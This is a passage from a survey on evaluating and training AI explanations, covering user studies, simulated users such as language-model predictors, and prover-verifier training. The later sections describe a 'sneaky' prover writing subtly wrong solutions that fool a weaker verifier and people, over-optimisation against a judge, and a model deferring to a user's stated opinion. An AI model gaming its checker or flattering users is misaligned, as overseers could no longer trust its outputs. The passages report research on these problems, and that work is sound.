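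Looking at the better half of participants is still arguably reasonable, because many participants never worked out how to use the explanations, and their guesses hide any difference between the explanation types. When Nofshin and colleagues asked about strategies after the practice cases, at most 36 of the 156 participants described a sensible way of using the explanations, such as checking whether the attribution for glow was zero. Up to 44 ignored the explanations or found them unhelpful, and many of these tried to guess the doctor's rule from the practice cases. Reasonable strategies were more common when the explanation had the property that the simulation had picked out. The better half may therefore show how an explanation can help someone who has learned to use it, which is more relevant to a bank that trains its compliance officers than to applicants, who get a notice but no training.

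The claim about time pressure has the weakest support. The paper's text reports a significant advantage for sparse explanations (p < 0.01), but its table shows no significant difference across all participants in this condition, so the p-value seems to refer only to the better-performing half. Time pressure might explain why earlier studies of forward simulation disagree about compactness, as Nofshin and colleagues suggest, but this experiment hardly tests that idea.

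The study also had no group without explanations, so it can only rank the four types.

### What the properties stood for

Even if all 17 predictions had held, it would not be obvious what they supported, because each function links a property to something more specific.

In one of the study's counterfactual simulation cases, an alien's core temperature falls by 15, and the robust explanation gives temperature a weight of 20. The straight-line part of the alien's risk score falls by 300, and the wave part can change the score by at most 10, so the score must go down. A reader can predict this from the weight's positive sign. The exact slope at a single point is 20 + 100 cos(20x), which is negative at about 44% of points, and a reader who relied on it there would wrongly expect the score to rise. For a tiny change in temperature, however, the local slope would give the right answer and the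 robust explanation would often be wrong.

The robust explanation therefore did better because it was faithful to changes of the size used in the task. Nofshin and colleagues recognise this connection when they describe explanations that are more "globally" faithful to this function as robust. Some participants with robust explanations also did well without using them. They learned from the practice cases which measurements raised the risk and which lowered it, perhaps because an explanation that never changes is easy to ignore. As in the earlier income example, the right explanation depends on the size of the change the reader has in mind, and asking for more robustness is at best an indirect way to get that explanation.

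When checking for forbidden features, the participant only had to see whether one number was zero. A faithful explanation shows that number correctly, so faithfulness was almost certain to help. A bank that scores explanations by their overall faithfulness doesn't have the same assurance. With a squared-error loss, omitting the loan attribution's entry of −0.02 for gender adds only 0.0004 to the loss, while an error of 0.03 in the entry for income adds 0.0009. The income error counts more than twice as much, but the compliance officer can tolerate it, whereas the gender error makes her miss what she was looking for. She needs faithfulness about the forbidden feature in particular, so the bank should measure that separately.

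The comparison between faithful and sparse explanations in forward simulation is even harder to interpret. With the box function, a sparse explanation can also be perfectly faithful. To make the two types differ, Nofshin and colleagues lengthened the faithful explanations by adding or subtracting 0.6 where the true attribution was zero. By their own measure, the resulting explanations were slightly less faithful than the sparse ones (an error of 0.07 compared with 0.04). If people in a hurry do better with the sparse version, they may benefit from the shorter list, the absence of invented entries, or both.

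### Using the findings

Other researchers have begun to treat these results as general facts about tasks. Tadesse and colleagues cite the results to argue that users should be able to control trade-offs between properties. According to their summary, faithfulness matters more than low complexity for auditing a model, and robustness matters more than faithfulness for counterfactual reasoning. They also cite Colin and colleagues for the claim that smoothness matters more than faithfulness for detecting a model's biases. But Colin and colleagues compared existing types of saliency map and did not vary smoothness alone.

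The ranking for auditing is the best supported of the three, since both the survey and the experiment provide evidence for it. The ranking for counterfactual reasoning holds for one artificial function and large changes to its inputs. Neither ranking shows how much of one property to give up for another, which a bank would need to know to set the weights in an optimiser.

The bank can still use this evidence to decide what to test first. For its compliance officers, it could start with full attributions that are accurate about gender, compare them with a shorter version that always keeps the entry for gender, and leave out methods that drop small entries. It would then need to test the remaining candidates with officers reviewing real applications. Nofshin and colleagues suggest running a small pilot before the main study and adjusting the simulated user, for example by changing the depth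 of its tree, until it performs about as well as the people in the pilot.

Their experiment covers only decisions about individual cases. They leave for later work the question of which properties help someone decide whether to use a model at all, as a bank officer must when asked to approve a new loan model.

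## Simulated users in place of people

A bank that cannot recruit enough compliance officers for a study could have a program do their task instead. The program receives what an officer would see, such as an application and an explanation, and answers the same question. Its success rate is the explanation's score. Nofshin and colleagues used a small decision tree as the program. Other researchers use neural networks or large language models, which can handle more kinds of task and explanation but may reach their answers in ways that no person would.

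### Training a network to do the user's task

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced SimEvals, a three-step procedure to help researchers decide which explanations to include in a user study. Most studies have room for only a few methods, and researchers often pick the best-known ones.

1. The researcher generates many examples of the task. Each contains the information a participant would see and the correct answer.
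2. A machine-learning program, called the agent, learns from some of these examples, much as people learn in a practice round.
3. The researcher tests the agent on new examples, then repeats the procedure with a new agent for each type of explanation.

They compared agents with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which they used the human results of Hase and Bansal. In the second, users saw the price a model had given a piece of furniture and said whether that price would rise if the item were longer. In the third, users judged whether a model had been trained on faulty data, in which the average age, 38, replaced the real ages of some high earners. For the second and third tasks, they recruited 20 people for each type of explanation. Participants practised on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 more.

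The agents' scores below are for the largest amount of data in each test. A GAM is a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves themselves serve as the explanation.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchor | 94% | 76% |
| | None | 89% | 71% |
| Effect of greater length | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
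| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | None | 60% | 49% |
| Faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | None | 67% | 41% |

When an explanation gave the agent a large advantage, it also gave people a large advantage. The evidence is weakest for forward simulation, where the margins of error for people overlap. LIME was the best explanation for the furniture task but nearly useless for finding faulty data, so no single score for LIME could have predicted both results.

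The furniture result makes sense because a LIME coefficient estimates the slope of the model near the input, so its sign directly answers the question. A SHAP value compares the input with an average. If an applicant's income is below average, the SHAP value for income will usually be negative, even though earning more would raise her score.

The simulation also helped the researchers design the study. The agent detected the faulty data only 63% of the time when it was given SHAP attributions for one person at a time, but it was almost always right when given attributions for 100 people. The researchers therefore knew before recruiting anyone that participants would need to see many attributions at once, so they plotted 1,000 of them on charts.

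The agents did far better than people, and not only because they had more practice. After 16 furniture examples, about as many as people had, the agent was right 94.5% of the time with LIME. But this depended on the type of agent. One built from decision trees scored 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. A researcher who gave an agent as much practice as people had could therefore have found LIME either excellent or worthless, depending on the agent. Chen and colleagues warn against using an agent's accuracy to predict human accuracy, and advise researchers to rely only on statistically significant differences between explanations.

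They give several reasons for the gap. Extra detail can help an agent but overwhelm a person. People in their pilot studies struggled with three or more features, so the final furniture task had two. Many pilot participants also misread the importance scores when the instructions defined them in detail, taking a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more. The agent received only the numbers, so no definition could mislead it.

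An agent can also succeed with an explanation that would mislead people, so Chen and colleagues recommend checking faithfulness and robustness separately. Suppose the bank leaves gender out of the loan attribution but still shows the total, −0.85. The remaining entries add up to −0.83, and an agent could learn that such a gap means the model used gender. It would then do the compliance officer's job perfectly, but few officers would think to add up the entries.

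### Language models as predictors

A network of this kind needs new training examples for every task, whereas a language model needs only instructions and can read explanations in words. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) used a language model as the predictor in a benchmark for explanations of other language models. Its yes-or-no questions, on topics such as moral dilemmas and hiring, had no objective answers, so the predictor couldn't succeed just by knowing the right ones. Each scenario had five gaps that different phrases could fill. Some phrases appeared only in the test, so the predictor couldn't rely only on having seen similar questions.

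GPT-4 was the predictor. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar practice questions, the explained model's probability of answering yes to each, and explanations of those answers. It then predicted the probability for the new question, for which it had no explanation. The main measure of error was the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

error = y ln(y/p) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − y)/(1 − p)]

Here y is the model's probability of answering yes and p is the prediction. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting 60% when the true probability is 80% gives an error of 0.09.

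Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation on two language models: a similar question that had received a different answer, the model's own reasoning, and two types of lists of important words. Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 for the second. With explanations, it was 0.09 to 0.10 for the first and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so none of the four reliably helped.

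This could mean that the explanations were poor or that GPT-4 could not use explanations at all. To find out which, Mills and colleagues replaced the language model being explained with a simple formula whose weights they knew. A vague but correct description of the formula reduced GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and a list of the weights reduced it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use a good explanation, at least for a formula this simple.

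Mills and colleagues also had ten people make predictions for five of the twelve topics. Overall, no explanation clearly helped people either. But on hiring decisions, the model's reasoning and the lists of important words helped people, while GPT-4 did just as well without them. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on almost every topic, so it had less to gain. The researchers therefore think the benchmark is more likely to rate a useful explanation as useless than the reverse. The two models being explained had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2023, so the result may not hold for explanations written by current models.

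ConSim, a test from 2025, uses a language model as a simulated user to compare concept-based explanations, which describe a model's internal activity in terms of concepts such as "dentistry". The simulated user sees 20 texts with a classifier's labels and explanations, then predicts the classifier's labels for 20 new texts. The researchers choose the texts so that the classifier is wrong about half of them. Poché and colleagues report that the methods for extracting concepts ranked much the same across datasets, classifiers and simulators. Three methods did well, and two others led to worse predictions than giving no explanation.

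### Two shortcuts

In September 2026, Poché, who had led the work on ConSim, and colleagues published a replication and critique of it. They reproduced the broad ranking, then extended the test to attributions and written rationales, with four language models as simulators. The classifiers labelled film reviews, news stories, short messages by emotion, and biographies by profession.

The trouble appeared when they gave the simulator almost nothing. It saw the names of the classes and the text to label, but no explanations and no examples of what the classifier had done. It still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5, because the classifier was wrong half the time. To reach 0.7, a simulator that matched all the classifier's correct labels would also have to match 40% of its errors:

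0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The simulator had no information about this classifier, so it probably labelled the texts itself and was misled by many of the same ones.

The simulators usually made the same predictions with and without explanations. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally added one to three percentage points, and rationales gave no reliable improvement. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, mostly did worse with explanations.

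Even bad explanations made little difference to the score. For a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", while another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. The average score was 0.712 with both methods. The test also found no significant differences in 45 pairwise comparisons of ten attribution methods.

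The shortcut can also lower a score. On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the true label more than 90% of the time, so they matched the classifier's output only about half the time. Telling a simulator to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree" generally made its predictions worse.

Poché and colleagues call their account a hypothesis, because the explanations may instead have contained little useful information. The best evidence for it is that explanations helped most with labels that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. The simulator could not predict these reliably on its own, so the explanations were more likely to influence its answers.

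ConSim guards against this shortcut by hiding the class names. The simulator is given "Class_0" and "Class_1" instead of "surgeon" and "dentist" and must infer their meanings from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this defence with a deliberately empty explanation that gave only the class's real name, such as "surgeon" for a text the classifier labelled Class_0.

This explanation beat every real method, scoring 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best concept method. When the class names were visible, it scored only 0.002 higher than no explanation. Nearly all of its benefit therefore came from telling the simulator what the labels meant, so the simulator could go back to doing the task itself. Some of the real methods probably benefited in the same way, since words like "teeth" and "dentistry" also reveal which class is which. Removing the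 class names from explanations would not help much, because synonyms would still reveal them.

They recommend several remedies:

- Test on more of the model's errors. If the classifier is wrong about 80% of the texts, a simulator that shares 40% of its errors scores at most 0.52 instead of 0.7. On a yes-or-no task, though, this creates a new shortcut, because a simulator that always gives the wrong answer would score 0.8.
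- Include an explanation that only reveals the labels, and distrust any ranking in which it wins.
- Use several simulators, preferably capable ones, and report their results separately.
- Repeat the test enough times for stable results, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance.
- Choose unfamiliar or difficult tasks that the simulator cannot easily solve by itself.

All four simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without reasoning first. Current frontier models would probably be better at imitating a classifier when told to, but they would also be better at doing the classifier's task themselves, so it is hard to predict how the results would change.

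### Information about the model or about the question

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, seems to find the opposite, since self-explanations did make its predictor models more accurate. But the two studies tested different kinds of explanation. In the work by Poché and colleagues, a separate language model wrote the rationales for the classifier's labels, so they could not contain information held only in the classifier. A self-explanation comes from the model being predicted, so it might contain such information.

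The explanation might also just contain useful thoughts about the question. One way to tell is to give the predictor an explanation from a different model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* did this with 1,204 pairs of questions about short passages. The predictor, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question and had to predict its answer to the other.

Llama's step-by-step reasoning made predictions of Llama's answers 24.0 points more accurate. It also improved predictions of two other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points, only about 2 points less than the average of 20.3 gained from those models' own reasoning. Most of the gain seems to have come from reasoning about the passage that would have helped predict any of the models' answers. Explanations that the models wrote after answering added only 2.8 to 4.5 points.

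None of this refutes the finding by Mayne and colleagues, who used other models and questions. But it means that a gain in prediction is not, by itself, evidence that an explanation shows how a particular model works. A bank that wants such evidence should check how much explanations from another model improve prediction.

The result can also depend on how the simulated user learns. In the same study, a small model learned from the explained model's answers and explanations, instead of reading the explanations during the test. The two approaches gave consistent results for step-by-step reasoning, but for attributions in fixed wording, their results had a weak or negative correlation.

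### People and language models on the same questions

In the most direct comparison, the January 2026 study by Hong and Roth, 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 did the same task. GPT-3.5 matched people's predictions 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. GPT-4.1 matched them 56.6% of the time in both cases, averaged over the types of question, so the stronger model was no closer to people.

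These agreement rates are low for yes-or-no predictions, since two coin flips would agree half the time. GPT-3.5 was right about 74% of the time with explanations on the full set of questions, and people were right 63% of the time on their set. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree about 56% of the time, which is not much less than they did. The comparison is rough because the question sets differed, but it suggests that the models and the people mostly made different mistakes.

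The models also seemed to benefit far more from explanations than people did. Averaged over all the explained models, accuracy rose by about 30 points for GPT-3.5 and 15 for GPT-4.1, compared with 2 for people. Much of this difference arose because the models could decline to answer, which was marked wrong, while people always had to choose. In one typical case, the explanations mainly led GPT-3.5 to answer more questions. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 84% to 88%.

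The types of question on which explanations helped also differed. The table gives the gains, in percentage points, with GPT-4's explanations. For GPT-4.1, the gains are averages over step-by-step reasoning and explanations written after the answer.

| Follow-up question | People's gain | GPT-4.1's gain | Agreement with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds background facts | 6 | 1.4 | 48% |
| Replaces a key term | 4 | 20.3 | 48% |
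| Changes an assumption | 4 | 21.6 | 60% |
| Changes a word such as "all" or "some" | 2 | 22.1 | 52% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 1 | 16.7 | 54% |
| Written by Llama | 0 | 18.7 | 74% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | −2 | 20.2 | 60% |

GPT-4.1 gained least on the questions with added background facts, where people gained most. Even without explanations, it had guessed on nearly all of these questions, so it had little room to improve. The human gains are each based on only 100 questions and are too small to establish a firm ranking. Still, a researcher who used GPT-4.1 to find where explanations help people would have had no reason to pick the questions with added facts.

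### Language models as raters

Language models can also rate explanations instead of using them for a task. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 take four roles (machine-learning developer, data scientist, manager and end user) and rate explanations from five methods. It scored eight qualities from 1 to 7, averaging 5.7 for clarity but only 2.9 for how much an explanation would help someone take the right next step. It generally gave its lowest ratings as an end user.

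In a comparison with 48 people, the model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693 with the human ratings. This is a strong correlation, but about half of the variation in the rankings is not shared. Fleischhauer and colleagues do not propose the model's ratings as a direct substitute for human assessments.

GPT-5.4 rated faithfulness, one of the eight qualities, from the explanation, the name of the method and a description of the task. It could not run the model being explained to see how that model's output changed. Its faithfulness ratings barely correlated with a test that removes the most important features (−0.13). They correlated strongly with measures of robustness (up to 0.75), though this may partly reflect SHAP generally doing better than LIME on both.

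The choice of method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. This is suspicious because, in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, a method's performance depended heavily on the model it explained. GPT-5.4 may have based its ratings largely on the methods' reputations. One could check this by leaving out the methods' names, or by labelling one method's output with another's name.

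In an earlier study, *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people, GPT-4o and a smaller Mistral model to predict how a classifier would label iris flowers and to rate the explanations. They concluded, more cautiously, that language models can assess explanations effectively with subjective ratings but are not yet ready to replace human judges.

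Their prompt required the models to score statements such as "I trust this explanation to guide my decision-making process", even when they had received no explanation. One reason to treat these scores with caution is that they are at best guesses at how much trust a person would report. Good guesses would still be useful to a bank that wants to know whether applicants will find a notice confusing. But people's own ratings often fail to reveal faulty explanations, as in the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, so a program that predicted those ratings perfectly would miss the same faults.

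### Checking a simulated user against people

A simulated user is most useful for ruling out explanations. Suppose an agent is given 1,000 labelled applications and still cannot determine from the attributions whether the loan model used gender. The attributions probably don't contain that information, so the bank doesn't need its officers to test them. Before drawing this conclusion, the bank should check that the agent can do the task by giving it an explanation that plainly contains the answer, as Mills and colleagues did with their formula. It should also consider whether officers have relevant knowledge that the agent lacks. For example, an officer might know that a postcode in an attribution belongs to a women's hostel.

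A simulated user's success is much weaker evidence and cannot confirm that an explanation will help people. The agent may have used a pattern that people would overlook, solved the task without the explanation, or worked through one that a busy officer would not have the patience to finish.

To find out how far to trust one, the bank has to compare it with people on the same task, with the same explanations and under the same rules. If officers must always answer, so must the program. Both also need a condition without explanations. It should then compare averages and rankings separately, since a simulated user can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose three explanations improve officers' accuracy by different amounts:

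| | Explanation A | Explanation B | Explanation C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers | 2 points | 6 points | 10 points | 6 points |
| Simulator 1 | 10 points | 6 points | 2 points | 6 points |
| Simulator 2 | 22 points | 26 points | 30 points | 26 points |

Simulator 1 has exactly the right average but would lead the bank to choose the worst explanation. Simulator 2 greatly overestimates the benefit but correctly identifies the best explanation. The bank could therefore use Simulator 2 to choose between explanations, but should not rely on it to decide whether explanations are worth the cost.

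Three explanations are too few for a convincing test, because a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order right one time in six. With five, the chance falls to one in 120, but the bank would need enough officers to rank all five reliably. A simulator that ranks attributions as officers do may still rank self-explanations incorrectly, so the bank should repeat the comparison when it changes the task, the type of explanation or the simulator.

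## Training explanations to help a reader

Once a reader's success can be scored, a computer can search for explanations that raise the score, or train a model to write them. The score is the objective, like the formulas in "Optimising an explanation for chosen properties". Training can require thousands of scores, so most of this work replaces the human reader with a program.

### People inside the search

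An early exception kept people in the search. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018) looked for models that were accurate and also quick for a person to follow. They wrote the goal as finding the model M that maximises

p(X | M) × p(M)

Here p(X | M) is high if the model M fits the data X, and p(M), the prior, expresses a preference among models. Researchers usually set the prior with a formula, such as one that favours small models. Lage and colleagues measured it instead. They showed people a decision tree and some inputs, timed how long they took to say what the tree would output, and assigned a higher prior to trees with shorter times.

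1. A computer trained 500 decision trees for each dataset with varied settings, and considered only trees above an accuracy threshold.
2. People answered eight questions about one tree.
3. A Gaussian process estimated the response time for every untested tree, on the assumption that trees relying on similar features take similar times. It also gave the uncertainty of each estimate.
4. The computer subtracted the uncertainty from the estimated time and chose the tree with the lowest result for people to test next.

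Suppose the estimate for tree A is 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and the estimate for tree B is 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate gives 18 for A and 16 for B, so people test B, which might turn out to be much quicker.

This method needs few human measurements because checking accuracy takes no human time and timing people on one tree also improves the estimates for similar trees. On census data, ten rounds with seven machine-learning researchers required about 560 answers. Timing 500 trees the same way would have required 28,000.

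Response times fell over the rounds in both the census search and a nine-person search using mushroom data, but the differences were not statistically significant. The mushroom search settled on trees with few nodes and short paths, while the census search settled on trees with few features. If these trends are real, no single measure of size would have suited both. Lage and colleagues also tried crowd workers in a pilot, but the workers' response times varied so much that one full search would have cost about $1,000.

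The score measured only how quickly people answered, not whether they answered correctly. This probably did little harm, because accuracy stayed above 85% and the search tested only ten trees. A much longer search might have found trees that led people to answer quickly but incorrectly.

### Rewarding a model when a simulator can predict it

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) replaced the person with a language model and optimised much harder. They treated a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, as the explanation. Their method has five steps.

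1. The researchers make pairs of questions. In one version, the original question contains a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and the changed question leaves the cue out. In the other, a language model writes a related question, perhaps asking for the least of something instead of the most.
2. The explained model answers both questions.
3. A simulator, which is another language model, sees the original question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the changed question. The reasoning succeeds if the prediction is right. The simulator also makes a prediction without the reasoning, as a baseline.
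4. If the reasoning fails, the explained model rewrites it, with up to ten attempts to make the simulator's prediction correct.
5. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. The researchers then repeat the process, for up to six rounds.

Leaving out a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the training loss is

loss = −R ln p(successful reasoning) − 0.4 R ln[1 − p(failed reasoning)]

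Here p is the probability that the model writes that reasoning and the answer that follows it. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning made the simulator's prediction better or worse.

Hase and Potts kept only the related questions on which the simulator's own answer differed from the explained model's. This guards against simulators that simply answer the question themselves, a problem described in "Simulated users in place of people".

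For the cues, they measured how well the simulator detected their influence:

G-mean = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognised as such)

A simulator that never reports influence gets a G-mean of zero, however rarely the cues matter. Training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of influenced answers before training and 87% afterwards, while false alarms stayed below 3%.

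In one test question, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model answered no and reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it gave reasons for answering yes, then wrote that it would adjust its response to fit her view, and answered no. The model still deferred to the user after training, but a reader could now see this in its explanation.

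The gains on related questions were much smaller, at about 2 points of accuracy. On two of the four datasets, the reasoning gave the simulator a bigger advantage after training, up from 1.5 to 2.4 points on one and from 1.5 to 3 points on the other. On the remaining two, the simulator's predictions also improved without the reasoning, because the model's answers had become easier to predict. Training for a reader can therefore change the model as well as its explanations, so a bank that trained its loan model this way would have to check whether the model still made the same decisions.

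The improvement also did not carry over well to other kinds of question. In an experiment with a different model, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues that favoured an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues that argued against one. Training on cues did not help with related questions, and training on related questions did not help with cues. The readers were all language models, so these results do not show whether people would benefit.

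### Explanations that misled the better readers

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) reported less encouraging results for explanations of behaviour in real conversations. In one example, Google's model Gemma misstated the range of a function with inputs named "max" and "min". The function returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers' system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

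A language model found thousands of unexpected behaviours like this one. It ran 5 to 15 experiments on each, changing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred, and then wrote a report on the causes. Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to write similar reports about their own behaviour. They trained the model with 8 billion parameters on about 22,000 reports and the one with 397 billion on about 34,000.

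Five simulators of different strengths then predicted whether particular changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour. They saw either the conversation alone or the conversation with the model's explanation. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Explanations from the trained models helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate, because the explanations were confident about which specific changes would alter the behaviour and were often wrong.

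The same explanations can help one reader and harm another. Suppose 70% of their claims are right and two loan officers always follow them. A new officer who would have been right 60% of the time without explanations gains 10 percentage points in accuracy, while an experienced officer who would have been right 80% of the time loses 10.

The difference in training probably explains part of the contrast with Hase and Potts. They used a reader's success to decide which reasoning to encourage, so reasoning that misled the reader became less likely. The models in the later study imitated finished reports, and no reader scored what they wrote. The reports contained results of experiments that the models had not run, such as how often an error occurred after a name change. A model can learn to write in this style without being able to predict the results, which would account for the confident mistakes.

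Training by imitation can teach a model to cite an influence on its answer even when that influence had no effect. Karvonen and colleagues asked the smaller Qwen model to explain answers that agreed with an opinion the user had stated. Before training, the model cited the opinion in 1% of cases, whether or not the opinion had affected the answer. After training, it cited the opinion in 84% of cases where the opinion had affected the answer and 82% of cases where it had not. The larger model distinguished the two kinds of case better, with rates of 61% and 31%.

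The tasks also differed. In the cue experiments, researchers planted one known influence and the model chose between two answers, whereas real conversations are longer and contain several plausible causes. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the earlier method gained about 35 points with cues but only 2 on more general questions, so the two studies disagree less than their main results suggest.

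They also trained the same Qwen models to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a particular change would alter their behaviour. This worked much better, even on conversations from a new source, and brought the models roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8, which is much stronger than the smaller Qwen. The models could therefore learn information from the experiments but could not reliably turn it into open-ended explanations. A Llama model trained on the same data predicted the smaller Qwen's behaviour equally well, so the smaller Qwen showed no special insight into itself.

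Karvonen and colleagues caution that their test may understate what the models learned, partly because strong simulators already predicted well and had little room to improve. This could explain why the explanations did not help those simulators, but not why the explanations made their predictions worse.

### Chess concepts that another network could learn

The next two studies went on to test people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for concepts in the program's internal activity by comparing the sequence of moves it preferred with sequences it had rejected. A concept is a list of numbers v that satisfies

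v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal activity at matching points in the preferred and rejected sequences. The dot again means multiplying paired entries and adding the products. Among the lists that satisfy this condition, the method chooses one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves many of them at zero.

This produced many concepts, some of which applied to only one position. To find the teachable ones, Schut and colleagues used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only the concepts that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games,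 which removed 27.1% of the rest.

Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on some of the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Each player saw only 36 or 48 puzzles across the three stages. The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for the first three players and 16 for the fourth. If so, correct answers rose from 13 to 24 out of 52, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle.

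All four grandmasters improved, which is promising but does not show that the filter worked. None of them studied concepts that the student network had failed to learn, and none studied random positions, although the experiment with the network included that control. The new puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues warn that teaching another AI system may differ from teaching people. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because in the second round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

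### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a language model on school mathematics problems to write solutions that a much smaller model could check. They call this property legibility. It differs from faithfulness because a reader can confirm that a solution is correct without learning how the model found it. Similarly, a bank could give a rejected loan applicant reasons that she could check against her records, even if its model had based the decision on different ones.

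When they rewarded the model only for correct answers, it solved more problems but its solutions became largely unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate. To prevent this, Kirchner and colleagues trained two models against each other in rounds:

1. The smaller model, called the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
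2. The larger model, called the prover, learns to write solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role, it earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round.

Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those the model wrote before this training. The model also solved substantially more problems than before, though fewer than the model rewarded only for correct answers.

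Contractors became worse at judging the sneaky solutions as the mistakes in them grew subtler. This result comes from a pilot study with design flaws, but it suggests mistakes that fool a small model can also fool people.

A more capable verifier is not always a better stand-in for the reader. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when it had a ten-thousandth, and when it was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but poorly legible. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily imitate the mistakes of a verifier its own size.

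### How optimisation exploits a stand-in

Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for a high score from the verifier, whether or not the answer was correct. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the prover's answers were right. By then, the verifier was giving high scores to the prover's wrong solutions. Researchers call it over-optimisation when a score keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has begun to fall.

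A stand-in's score can overstate how much an explanation helps people, because it combines that help (u) with the effect of features that work only on the stand-in (e). Suppose score = u + e, and u and e vary independently among 100 candidate explanations, each following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest score will be about 3.5 points above the mean, and half of that will come from u, so people benefit half as much as the score suggests.

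Choosing among existing candidates limits the harm, because e can't exceed the highest value it already has among them. The AlphaZero filter, for example, discarded concepts but did not alter them to suit the student network. Training can create new explanations with ever larger e. If e is easier to raise than u, training will mostly raise e, and if raising e also lowers u, people will end up worse off.

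A model trained against a simulator might learn a phrase that leads the simulator to predict a changed answer but means nothing to people. The donut example reads naturally and shows no sign of this. Still, the optimisation method can affect what the model learns. When Hase and Potts used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own attempts, without rewriting, the average reasoning grew from 137 to 187 words. With rewriting, it stayed at about 133 words, but the G-mean on new kinds of cue was higher, at 81% instead of about 67%.

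One way to limit over-optimisation is to tie the reward to facts that the explanation cannot change, such as the right answer to a mathematics problem. Another is to retrain the stand-in on the examples that fooled it. Kirchner and colleagues retrained the verifier, their stand-in, even when they rewarded only its score, and in later rounds the prover generally took longer to fool it. But contractors became no better at judging the solutions, which suggests that a stand-in can become harder to fool without becoming more like a person. This experiment was another pilot with design flaws, however.

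Researchers should also test the trained explanations on several readers that played no part in the training, because the result can depend on the reader. Karvonen and colleagues used five simulators, and the training appeared to work when tested on the weakest but to do harm when tested on the strongest.

### Training for approval

Developers often train language models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A separate reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then learns to write text that the reward model scores highly. Training therefore optimises for a prediction of raters' approval, which is itself a proxy for understanding. Kirchner and colleagues compare this method to their experiment that rewarded only the verifier's score, because both can over-optimise a model against an imperfect judge.

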